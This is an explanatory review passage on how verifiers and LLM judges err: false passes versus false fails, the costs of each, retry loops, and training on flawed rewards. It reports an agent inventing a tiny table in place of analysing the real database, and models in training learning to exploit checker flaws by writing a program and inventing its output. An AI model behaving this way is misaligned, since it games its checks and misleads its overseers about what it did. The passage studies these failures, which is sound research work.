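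This regression assumes that a judge has the same *f* for every author, and the evidence on stronger authors contradicts that. Suppose a judge with a *g* of 4% passes 94.5% of a new model's feedback. About 93% of the feedback is valid if *f* is 75%, but only about 86% is valid if the new model's errors are harder to catch and *f* is 85%. The study's six authors were similar in quality, with five between 92.8% and 95.4% valid, so the small error there may not carry over to a much stronger model.

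### Deferring to an earlier verdict

Judges often receive other assessments along with the work, which a cheaper model may have screened or a reviewer may have commented on. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a false comment. Their judges could check an agent's work directly by running code, querying databases and inspecting files. The researchers recorded each judge's own verdict, then repeated the task with a note stating that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

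Across the five datasets combined, the false note overturned 11% to 38% of a judge's correct verdicts. The share was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and highest for Claude Opus 4.7, which had been the most accurate judge without the note. The highest figure on a single dataset was 77%, for Qwen3-235B on a set of database tasks, but it is based on only 47 verdicts.

One of those reversals shows a false pass developing. An agent had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but instead created and analysed its own tables with 12 rows.

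| | Judge without the note | Judge told that the work was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 30 | 11 |
| Looked at the agent's tables | Yes | Yes |
| Counted the rows in the real tables | Yes | No |
| Completeness score out of 100 | 25 | 95 |

The second judge did remark that the agent seemed to have made up sample data, but called this a minor concern.

In 67% of the harmful reversals by Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Opus 4.7, the judge collected the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note. Stopping early was therefore not the usual problem with the Claude models, and more tools would not prevent these reversals. The note's wording and claimed source also mattered. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, a note credited to a domain expert had about twice the effect of one credited to another LLM judge. Even a remark from someone who admitted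 to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

Deference to an earlier verdict does not inherently favour passing. On four of the five datasets, false reports of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false reports of success did, with 61% against 34% on the database tasks. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where false reports of failure overturned 21% and false reports of success 36%. Deference produces false passes when the earlier verdict was a pass, so in a chain of checks where each judge sees the previous verdict, a false pass at the first step can carry through to the last.

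Other context can have a smaller effect. In *Context Over Content* (2026), three judges became 2 to 4 percentage points more lenient on average when the prompt described the consequences of their verdict. None of the 4,560 explanations a reasoning model wrote mentioned those consequences, so a person reading them would not have found the cause.

### Strict judges and the limits of generalising

Four of the 27 judges in OSReward had a higher *g* than *f*. The table compares two of them with the most accurate judge and the most lenient one. The hard runs are a subset of 284, chosen mostly from runs on which the human annotators disagreed.

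| Judge | *f*, all runs | *g*, all runs | *f*, hard runs | *g*, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

A judge that rejects more good runs doesn't necessarily catch more bad ones. Haiku 4.5 rejected twice as many good runs as Opus 4.8 and still passed slightly more bad ones. GPT-5.2 passed fewer bad runs, but it rejected more than a quarter of the good ones.

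A more extreme exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that scores answers to mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi report that it passed only 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. This result is limited because the incorrect answers were correct ones that researchers had deliberately corrupted, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The result also depends on the score chosen as the threshold for passing. A lower threshold would have given more false passes and fewer false fails.

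In some smaller exceptions, judges score slightly lower than people do. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked about 1 percentage point lower than human experts, while the other four judges marked 2 to 7 points higher. An LLM judge in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) also scored reports slightly lower than people did.

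The same model can be lenient or strict depending on how people train and use it. After Sun and colleagues trained a small open model on about 97,000 examples of judged runs, its *f* fell from 40% to 14%, while its *g* rose from 1% to 13%. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for edited charts, adding four worked examples to the prompt cut Gemini 3 Pro's *f* from 36% to 16% but did not lower LLaVA-Critic-R1's. The comparison covers only bad charts, so it doesn't show whether the examples also made Gemini reject more good ones.

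The procedure around the model can matter even more. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents, compared two verifiers built on the same language model, using 450 runs that people had labelled. When the model only read the agent's actions and the criteria, 53% of the runs it accepted were real successes. When the model was part of a more structured verifier, 99% of the accepted runs were real successes, and the verifier also accepted more of the successful runs.

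An untested LLM judge is thus more likely to be lenient than strict, but the evidence doesn't support a standard figure for how lenient. Published false-pass rates range from 2% to nearly 100%. Many come from benchmarks that deliberately collect difficult cases, so they may overstate the rate on routine work. They may also understate it when the author of the work being judged is stronger than the models in the study.

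A single figure may not describe one judge's errors, even on one set of work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on the same responses, the direction of every judge's error depended on the criterion. A judge can therefore be too lenient on one criterion and too strict on another, yet look unbiased on average. These errors don't cancel out under all-pass grading. The judge fails sound tasks on the criterion where it is too strict, and passes tasks whose only defect falls under the criterion where it is too lenient.

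## When does a false pass do more harm than a false fail?

Incomplete tests and LLM judges tend to pass too much. Whether that is worse than failing too much depends on how much harm each error does, and researchers writing about verifiers often take the answer for granted. Quinn and colleagues, for example, argue that a false pass puts a broken agent into service while a false fail only leads to a retry, but they didn't measure the harm from either. They assume that a defect does more damage than another check, that nobody checks the work again after it passes, and that a retry is available. These assumptions often hold, but not always.

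### What each error costs

Let *q* be the share of work that is defective, *Cp* the cost of a false pass and *Cf* the cost of a false fail. (The earlier formula for the defect share among passes used *p* for this share. Here *p* will be the chance that one attempt is right.) If correct verdicts cost nothing, the expected loss per item is

*q* · *f* · *Cp* + (1 − *q*) · *g* · *Cf*.

In the 1,000-item example, with *f* = 20%, *g* = 5% and 100 defective items, the verifier makes 20 false passes and 45 false fails. The false passes do more total harm only if *Cp* is more than 2.25 times *Cf*. In the batch with 400 defective items, it makes 80 false passes and 30 false fails, so the false passes do more total harm even if *Cp* is only half of *Cf*. The type of error that does more harm per occurrence can therefore do less harm in total if it happens less often.

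The costs also give a rule for a single piece of work. Suppose it has a probability *r* of being defective. Passing it has an expected cost of *r* · *Cp*, and failing it has an expected cost of (1 − *r*) · *Cf*. Passing is cheaper when

*r* < *Cf* / (*Cp* + *Cf*).

If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold for rejecting work is a 50% chance that it is defective. If a false pass does 50 times as much harm as a false fail, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. In the batch with 100 defective items, 2.3% of the work that passes is defective, so at that harm ratio a pass from this verifier does not justify releasing the work.

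The table compares four policies for that batch, with the harm of a false fail set to 1. The "strict verifier" has the two error rates swapped, so *f* = 5% and *g* = 20%.

| Cost of a false pass | Pass only if the chance of a defect is below | Loss with the original verifier | Loss with the strict verifier | Loss if everything passes | Loss if everything fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65 | 185 | 100 | 900 |
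| 9 | 10% | 225 | 225 | 900 | 900 |
| 50 | 2% | 1,045 | 430 | 5,000 | 900 |

The original verifier is better when a false pass does less than nine times as much harm as a false fail, and the strict one is better above that. When a false pass does 50 times as much harm, following the original verifier is worse than rejecting everything.

The rule changes slightly if a person rechecks everything that fails, because the recheck costs the same whether or not the work is sound. Passing the work is then cheaper when *r* is below the cost of the recheck divided by *Cp*. If a recheck costs $40 and a missed defect costs $2,000, the threshold is again 2%.

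The cost of a false pass can vary widely, so a single figure for *Cp* can be unrepresentative. If 19 of 20 false passes each cost $10 to fix and the other costs $50,000, the average is about $2,500, even though nearly all of them are trivial. The average should also include only the defects that the verifier misses. A test suite that reliably catches crashes but misses spelling mistakes can have a high *f* and do little harm. Costs also vary by field. In legal work, for instance, one missed error can cost a client far more than a second reading.

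### A pass usually ends the checking

Someone usually looks again at work that fails. A programmer whose correct code fails a test will read the test, find the mistake, and complain or fix it, so the harm is limited to roughly the time and effort of that second look. Defective code that passes goes into use, and its defects may come to light only when they cause trouble. The harm can keep growing until someone notices.

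A verifier's maintainers hear about false fails from the people whose work it rejected, but hardly anyone complains that their work passed. If the maintainers loosen a check after each complaint, *g* will fall and *f* may rise without anyone deciding that it should. Formal audits can have the same bias. For example, OpenAI reviewed only the SWE-bench Verified problems that its model had often failed.

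A false pass can do serious harm when no later check follows it, as happened at the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. CrowdStrike reports that one of two updates it sent out on July 19 contained faulty data, and that its automated checker, the Content Validator, passed it because of a bug. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked as expected. The faulty update crashed Windows computers and, as Fortune (2024) reports, disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers.

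According to The Stack, CrowdStrike sent new versions of its main software first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it did not do this with updates of the kind that failed. Either step could have revealed the crash on a small number of machines. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages. The outage is an extreme case and is weak evidence of the average cost of a false pass, but staged release was the right kind of change because it lowers *Cp*, though it leaves *f* unchanged.

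Suppose a false pass does 50 units of harm if it reaches everyone, and 2 if a later check catches it first. If the later check catches 90% of false passes, their average harm is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8. With *Cf* = 1, the threshold for passing work rises from about 2% to about 13%. A lenient verifier that would be dangerous as the last check may therefore be acceptable as an early one.

The argument that false fails are easier to notice than false passes is weaker when nobody looks at the fails either. For example, a program may generate 1,000 candidate answers, keep those that pass, and delete the rest unread. Nobody will then notice if the verifier wrongly rejects a whole class of good answers.

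### Retrying until something passes

False passes do particular harm when a system keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. After each rejection the system starts again with the same chances, so the attempt it finally accepts is as likely to be right as any other attempt that passes. That chance is one minus the defect share among passes, or

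*p*(1 − *g*) / (*p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of accepted answers that are right does not depend on the number of attempts. Suppose 5% of attempts are right, and the verifier passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. It then accepts right answers on 5% of all attempts and wrong answers on 9.5%, so only 34% of accepted answers are right.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Nothing passes | Right answers among those accepted |
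|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 35.6% | 45.7% | 34% |
| 20 | 33.0% | 62.7% | 4.4% | 34% |
| No limit | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0% | 34% |

More attempts produce more right answers in total, because fewer tasks end without an accepted answer, but wrong answers increase in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026) proves the general version of this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, where the chance of ending with a right answer after *N* attempts is the 34% ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt has passed.

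The effect of each error rate is clearer in odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *g*) / *f*.

Raising *g* from 0 to 10% lowers these odds by a tenth, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 34% to 32%. Raising *f* from 10% to 20% instead halves the odds, and the share falls to 21%. For 95% of accepted answers to be right with *p* = 5% and *g* = 0, *f* would have to be below about 0.3%.

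If the false pass rate *f* is zero, every accepted answer is right and false fails only add retries. When each attempt has a *p* = 5% chance of being right, the system needs 20 attempts on average if the false fail rate *g* is 0, and 40 if *g* is 50%. A proof checker comes close to *f* = 0 if the formal statement is correct. When *f* is above zero, false fails do a little more harm, because each one throws away a right answer and gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong one.

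### Why later passes are less reliable

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being right. In a real collection of tasks, the easy ones pass early, and those left after several attempts are mostly hard. Right answers to hard tasks are rare, so a larger share of the answers that pass are wrong.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in solutions to mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted one, and had human experts recheck a random sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two LLM judges also marked a larger share wrong as the number of attempts rose, but their shares were much lower, ranging from 12% to 24% for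 one judge and from 7% to 13% for the other.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied the same problem in code. It used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier, and the larger test sets built by Liu and colleagues to determine which programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For many weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so those models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

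On the same HumanEval data, Iyengar found that the false-pass rate, *f*, rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the defect share among passes instead, so their seemingly opposite result does not necessarily contradict Iyengar's.

A strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch than a weak model's, yet fewer of its passing programs may be wrong because it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right on 10% of attempts and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass the tests (*f* = 1.5%), while a strong model is right on 90% of attempts with *f* = 31%. If the tests never reject a right program, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

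Stroebl and colleagues then penalized false passes. A correct program earned 1 point, a false pass lost a set number of points, and a task on which nothing passed scored 0. Computing time did not affect the score. They shuffled each model's 200 attempts 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every possible limit on attempts. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

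A simple model in the same paper shows why the best limit is so low. It divides tasks into easy and hard, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. Llama gets easy tasks right 87% of the time and hard tasks right 13% of the time. The tests pass every right program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following chances for each attempt, assuming that all earlier attempts failed.

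| Attempt | Right and passes | Wrong and passes | Wrong among those that pass | Worth making only if a false pass costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 16% | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 42% | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 58% | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 13% | 22% | 62% | 0.6 points |

After one rejection, the chance that the task is easy falls from 58% to 17%, and after two it is 3%. If the penalty for a false pass is 2 points, the system should stop after one attempt. If the penalty is 10, even the first attempt has a negative expected score, so the system should not try. Stroebl and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for other models and found that, with a penalty of 10, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all of them.

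The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and current models solve nearly all of these short exercises, so the particular limits are out of date. The limits also varied a lot between the models tested. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so the Code Llama models could make many more attempts when a false pass did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The arithmetic still applies to newer models wherever *f* is above zero and some tasks are much harder than others.

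The experiment also can't show that false passes are worse than false fails, because its verifier had essentially no false fails. Stroebl and colleagues removed tasks on which the original tests had rejected programs that passed a larger set of tests. They argue separately that false fails matter less because a system can try again.

Searching for new results makes the problem harder still. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a system that generates candidate findings, keeps those that pass and looks for more. A false fail slows the search, while a false pass adds an error to the findings the system keeps. If the system also trains on those findings, it may repeat the error. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new correct findings become rarer, but wrong candidates may remain just as common.

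Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, the verifier never rejects a correct one, and at most 10% of new additions may be wrong. If 10% of candidates are both correct and new, the false pass rate *f* can be as high as 2.2%. If only 1% are, *f* must be below 0.22%. A verifier that was accurate enough at the start can therefore let too many errors into the collection later, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. This result is theoretical and assumes that wrong candidates remain common. If the generator makes fewer mistakes over time, the limit on *f* falls more slowly.

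### When a rejection is final

The retry argument depends on having another attempt. Iyengar measured the effect of filtering on patches that a coding agent wrote for 492 problems in SWE-bench Verified. With one unfiltered patch per problem, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems. When an LLM judge filtered the patches first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected about 23% of the correct patches and the agent had no second try. Using no filter worked best with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more.

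The scoring in that comparison treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch, so *Cp* is effectively zero. The result would change if wrong patches did even modest harm. If the filter stopped half of them, it would be worth using once a wrong patch did about a fifth as much harm as a right one did good. The example still shows that the number of attempts affects which error matters. The chance of submitting a right answer is *p*(1 − *g*) with one attempt, which doesn't depend on *f*, but with unlimited attempts it depends heavily on *f*.

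Retries also fail when the verifier rejects every right answer for the same reason. Stroebl and colleagues mentioned this possibility but were unsure whether it occurs in practice. OpenAI's later review of SWE-bench Verified suggests that it does. The test that requires the name `get_annotation` will reject every correct patch that doesn't use that name, no matter how many attempts are made. The formula assumes that each right answer has an independent chance of passing, which is reasonable for a judge that errs at random but wrong for a faulty test.

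In some searches, a false fail does permanent damage and a false pass does almost none. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* gives an example with logic puzzles. Each puzzle has 50 true-or-false variables and about 200 conditions on them. A solver sets one variable at a time. If it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and tries something else.

A verifier can help a solver by predicting whether a partly completed puzzle can still be solved. If it predicts that the puzzle can't be solved, the solver abandons that branch. The researchers started with a perfect verifier and made a chosen share of its verdicts wrong, adding only false fails or only false passes at a time. A false fail makes the solver abandon a branch that contains a solution, and a false pass makes it continue down one that doesn't.

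| Error rate | Puzzles solved with false fails only | Puzzles solved with false passes only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

After a false pass, the solver wastes some time before it reaches a contradiction and backs up, but after a false fail it never returns to the abandoned branch. The verifier gives about 20 verdicts on the path to a solution, and one false fail is enough to block that path. If the errors are independent, a given path survives with probability (1 − *g*)<sup>20</sup>, which is 36% when the false-fail rate *g* is 5% and 12% when it is 10%. The solver succeeded more often than this because many puzzles can be solved in more than one way. At the same *g*, a longer path would be less likely to survive.

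False passes didn't lead to wrong solutions here because the solver can always detect a contradiction later by applying the conditions. But they can slow the solver enough that it runs out of time. With the verifier switched off, which amounts to passing every branch, the solver finished only 51% of the puzzles within its budget. It backed up about 518 times for each puzzle it solved, compared with about twice when the verifier was perfect.

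The puzzles and the retry example differ in which verdict is final. When a system retries, a pass ends the search, while a fail only leads to another attempt. In the puzzles, a fail permanently rules out part of the search, while a pass leads to more checking. Many practical procedures have stages of both kinds. A laboratory that screens 10,000 compounds with a cheap test and then studies the survivors carefully should make the cheap test lenient, since the careful study will catch most false passes but nobody will look again at a good compound that the first test rejected. The careful study should be stricter, because the compounds it passes go on to patients.

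### Reviewers who stop reading

False fails can also cause false passes. If a verifier rejects too much sound work, the people who handle its rejections may start to override them without looking closely. Hospitals have long seen this with software that checks prescriptions and warns doctors about allergies or dangerous drug combinations. Each warning is a fail that the doctor can override.

Clinicians override most of these warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 warnings about drug combinations at one hospital and found that clinicians overrode 92% of them. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

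An override doesn't prove the warning was wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined a warning about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which doctors overrode 59.6% of the time. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's records or discuss it with the patient. Many were acting on the warning in ways the software didn't offer.

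A medical centre described in the 2025 review provides better evidence that many warnings are unnecessary. Its software gave an average of 48 warnings per patient admission, and a later check found that 92% were clinically insignificant. The centre replaced the system with a more selective one with 75% fewer warnings, which staff accepted more readily.

Overriding can become a habit, so that doctors miss the warnings that matter, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out. Direct evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that overrides are common. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 warnings per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The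 study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared different nurses at one point in time, so busier or more difficult wards could explain some of the difference.

More selective warnings seem to get more attention. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), the software warned about certain painkillers only when a patient's genes affected how the body processes them. Clinicians overrode 37% of those warnings, but the share was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine, so the setting also matters.

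The 1,000-item example shows how overrides can cancel the benefit of a strict verifier. In the batch with 100 defects, the original verifier fails 125 items, 36% of them wrongly, and the strict one fails 275, 65% of them wrongly. If reviewers read every fail carefully and always decide correctly, 20 defective items get through with the original verifier and 5 with the strict one. But if the strict verifier's false alarms lead reviewers to override about 16% of its fails unread, about 20 defective items get through with it too. At 50%, about 52 get through, more than twice as many as with the original verifier and careful reviewers.

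More generally, if reviewers override a share *o* of all fails without reading them, the false-pass rate of the whole procedure rises from *f* to *f* + (1 − *f*)*o*. With *f* = 20% and *o* = 90%, it is 92%. This matters only where someone can override the verifier. If a program automatically discards whatever fails, false alarms don't lead to overrides, although the program's owner may eventually switch the verifier off.

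### Urgent work and reversible work

Delay can make a false fail expensive. Suppose attackers are already using a security hole that costs a company $10,000 for each day it stays open. A programmer writes a fix, which will be a day late if the verifier fails it. Releasing a faulty fix would cost $5,000 more than leaving the hole open. The threshold is then 10,000 / (5,000 + 10,000), so the company should release the fix unless it is more than 67% likely to be faulty.

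CrowdStrike faced a version of this choice. The update that caused the outage was meant to detect a type of attack, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike reveals what went wrong*. Holding it back would have left customers less protected for a time, which is a reason to release such updates quickly. It is a much weaker reason to release them to everyone at once, since trying the update on a few machines first might have taken only a short time.

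False passes do the least harm when the work is quick and easy to undo. If a writing program suggests a bad change to a sentence, the user can reject it in a second, but the user never sees a good suggestion that the verifier blocks. If showing a bad suggestion does a quarter as much harm as blocking a good one, the program should show any suggestion that is less than 80% likely to be bad. This assumes that the user reads the suggestions. If the user accepts them all unread, no one catches the bad ones, and a false pass does more harm.

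Withdrawing the work does not always undo its effects. According to TechRadar, the CrowdStrike update affected machines that were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. Those 78 minutes were enough to disrupt hospitals and banks. Similarly, someone who emails a wrong figure can send a correction at once but can't reverse a decision that a reader has already made.

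## What happens to a model trained on a verifier that gives false passes?

In training, a false pass makes the model more likely to produce similar work again. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies in their survey that the damage depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce false passes at will. This helps explain why some researchers find that models tolerate very poor verifiers, while others find that one small flaw ruins the training.

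### From verdicts to rewards

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm computes a score for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

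If two of eight answers pass, each pass scores +1.73 and each fail −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

If the verifier's errors are random, right answers receive an average reward of 1 − *g* and wrong answers an average of *f*. The difference is Youden's *J*, or 1 − *f* − *g*, which was 0.75 for the verifier in the 1,000-item example. Subtracting the group average cancels any reward that right and wrong answers share, so only this difference pushes the model toward right answers.

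Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect over a whole training run. When *J* is positive, the model keeps improving, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. By their rough rule, a *J* of 0.5 doubles the training steps needed. When *J* is zero, the model drifts. When *J* is negative, the model gets worse because wrong answers are rewarded more than right ones.

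On this analysis, random errors delay learning but do not lower the accuracy that the model eventually reaches, provided that training continues for long enough and the algorithm does not penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Many algorithms do apply such a penalty, and training then settles at a level that depends on *J*.

### False passes and false fails at the same *J*

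Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They treated the test suites' verdicts as correct and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. After 1,410 training steps, they measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaging over five runs for each setting. It had solved 12.8% before training.

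| *J* | *f* | *g* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

At a *J* of 0.3, the model gained 1.8 percentage points with false passes only and 3.2 points with false fails only, compared with 8.0 points with a perfect verifier. False passes therefore reduced the gain more, but the difference was 1.4 points in one small model, and the results table doesn't show how much the five runs varied.

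The reason for the difference is also unsettled. Rad and colleagues say the difference fits their formulas for the late stage of training. But in those formulas, wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false fails, which would favour the verifier that gives only false passes.

A better explanation is the division by the standard deviation in their equations. When the model is usually wrong, a verifier with no false passes gives few rewards, all of them to right answers, and dividing by the small spread in rewards makes each reward count for more. A verifier with an *f* of 70% rewards most answers, so the right ones hardly stand out. The same equations imply that the advantage reverses once the model gets more than half its answers right. The experiment can't test this, because the model never solved much more than a fifth of the problems. If the equations are right, false passes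 do more harm than false fails on hard problems but not on easy ones.

Training tolerates false passes much better than retrying does. With an *f* of 70% and a model that is right 12.8% of the time, only about 17% of the answers that pass are right, so a system that stopped at the first pass would be wrong about five times out of six. The model still improved in training because right answers passed more often than wrong ones.

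### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random verifier error a larger model could tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 of the Python problems in MBPP and used the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, each time the model attempted a problem, they reversed every test result for the whole group of answers with a set probability. They then scored the model on 90 other problems, using the correct test results.

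The model passed 48.7% of the tests before training and 89.0% after training without errors. With 5% to 20% of the groups reversed, the score stayed within 1 point of 89.0%. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40%.

Reversing a whole group turns every positive score into an equally large negative one. If this happens to 20% of groups, the reversed updates cancel a quarter of the good ones on average, leaving 60% of the original signal. *J* is also 60% when *f* and *g* are both 20%.

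Plesner and colleagues do not claim a safe threshold, because the 95% interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points with 20% of groups reversed. They tested on only 90 problems. Their design can't show whether false passes or false fails are worse, because swapping the two error rates leaves the training signal essentially unchanged. They also kept a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. The errors never affected this penalty, and some of the improvement may come from learning that format.

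Errors in individual verdicts can change which answers in a group look best, so they did more harm than errors in whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of the results separately for each answer, the best score during training fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. Reversing 10% of the results separately for each test lowered it to 85.4%. They ran each of these settings only twice.

Some models tolerate fewer reward errors than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

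### Weak tests that the model does not exploit

Errors in real test suites are systematic rather than random. A test that misses a bug will miss it every time, so the model can repeatedly earn the same undeserved reward. Zhang tested whether this does lasting damage, using MBPP's few original tests and the much larger set of added tests.

Zhang preregistered the design and criteria for the main comparison. The comparison used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, each trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs each. One copy received its rewards from the original tests and the other from the added tests. Zhang then used the added tests to score both copies on 292 other tasks.

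The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the other tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for an acceptable loss. Small models from two other families also stayed below that limit.

The model did not learn to seek out the gaps in the tests. Of the programs that earned a reward, 14.5% failed the added tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter. Zhang's audit had confirmed that about half of these programs were really wrong. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. One task produced most of the wrong programs, and those were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. A correct program and a false pass in the same group receive the same score, so the reward does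 not favour the wrong one.

In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every program that passed the original tests failed the added ones, so only false passes earned a reward. The share of false passes still did not grow during training.

This is good evidence that the leaky tests did little harm in this setting, but training improved both copies by less than 3 points, so there was little improvement to lose. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain. The added tests also reject some correct programs, so Zhang compared a verifier that gives more false passes with one that gives more false fails. Training on a suite with fewer errors of both kinds might have produced a better model than either.

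Fixed errors can do more damage when they match the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a study that replaced the answer keys for math problems with wrong answers the model had given. With an altered key, the verifier passes the model's usual mistake and fails the right answer. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

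### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The worst results occur when a feature that the model can add to any answer earns a pass whether or not the answer is right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by adding deliberate flaws to an exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps to add and subtract several decimal numbers, and used the original checker to track the models' true accuracy. When the models were trained with no flaw in the checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

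| Flaw in the checker | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or random false fails | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Fails right answers that use a common notation | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Fails right answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Passes wrong answers close to the right number | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Passes any answer with a word that suits normal solutions | Accuracy stops rising too early |
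| Passes any answer with a word that goes with a bad method | Accuracy collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 85.6% when the verifier had no flaw, 64.3% when the flaw involved a word that suited normal solutions, and 0.6% when it involved a word that went with a bad method.

When the model used one of the two words, it still did its normal calculation. Almost every answer soon passed, whether right or wrong, so the scores within a group were all zero and learning stopped. In the formula, *f* had risen to nearly 100% and *J* had fallen to zero. When the model used the other word, it wrote a short program and invented its output. At the start, an ordinary solution passed only when it was right, about a fifth of the time, while an answer in this new style always passed, so the model moved to the new style and stopped doing the arithmetic.

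Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many short phrases. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases found in worse answers led to collapse, and phrases found in better answers usually led to an early plateau. Rare phrases found in worse answers tended to disappear before they caused any harm.

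The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how accurate the model became. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that passed wrong answers if they were slightly too high or slightly too low. When they changed it to pass only the errors on one side, the initial false-pass rate fell, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards now pushed them consistently in one direction.

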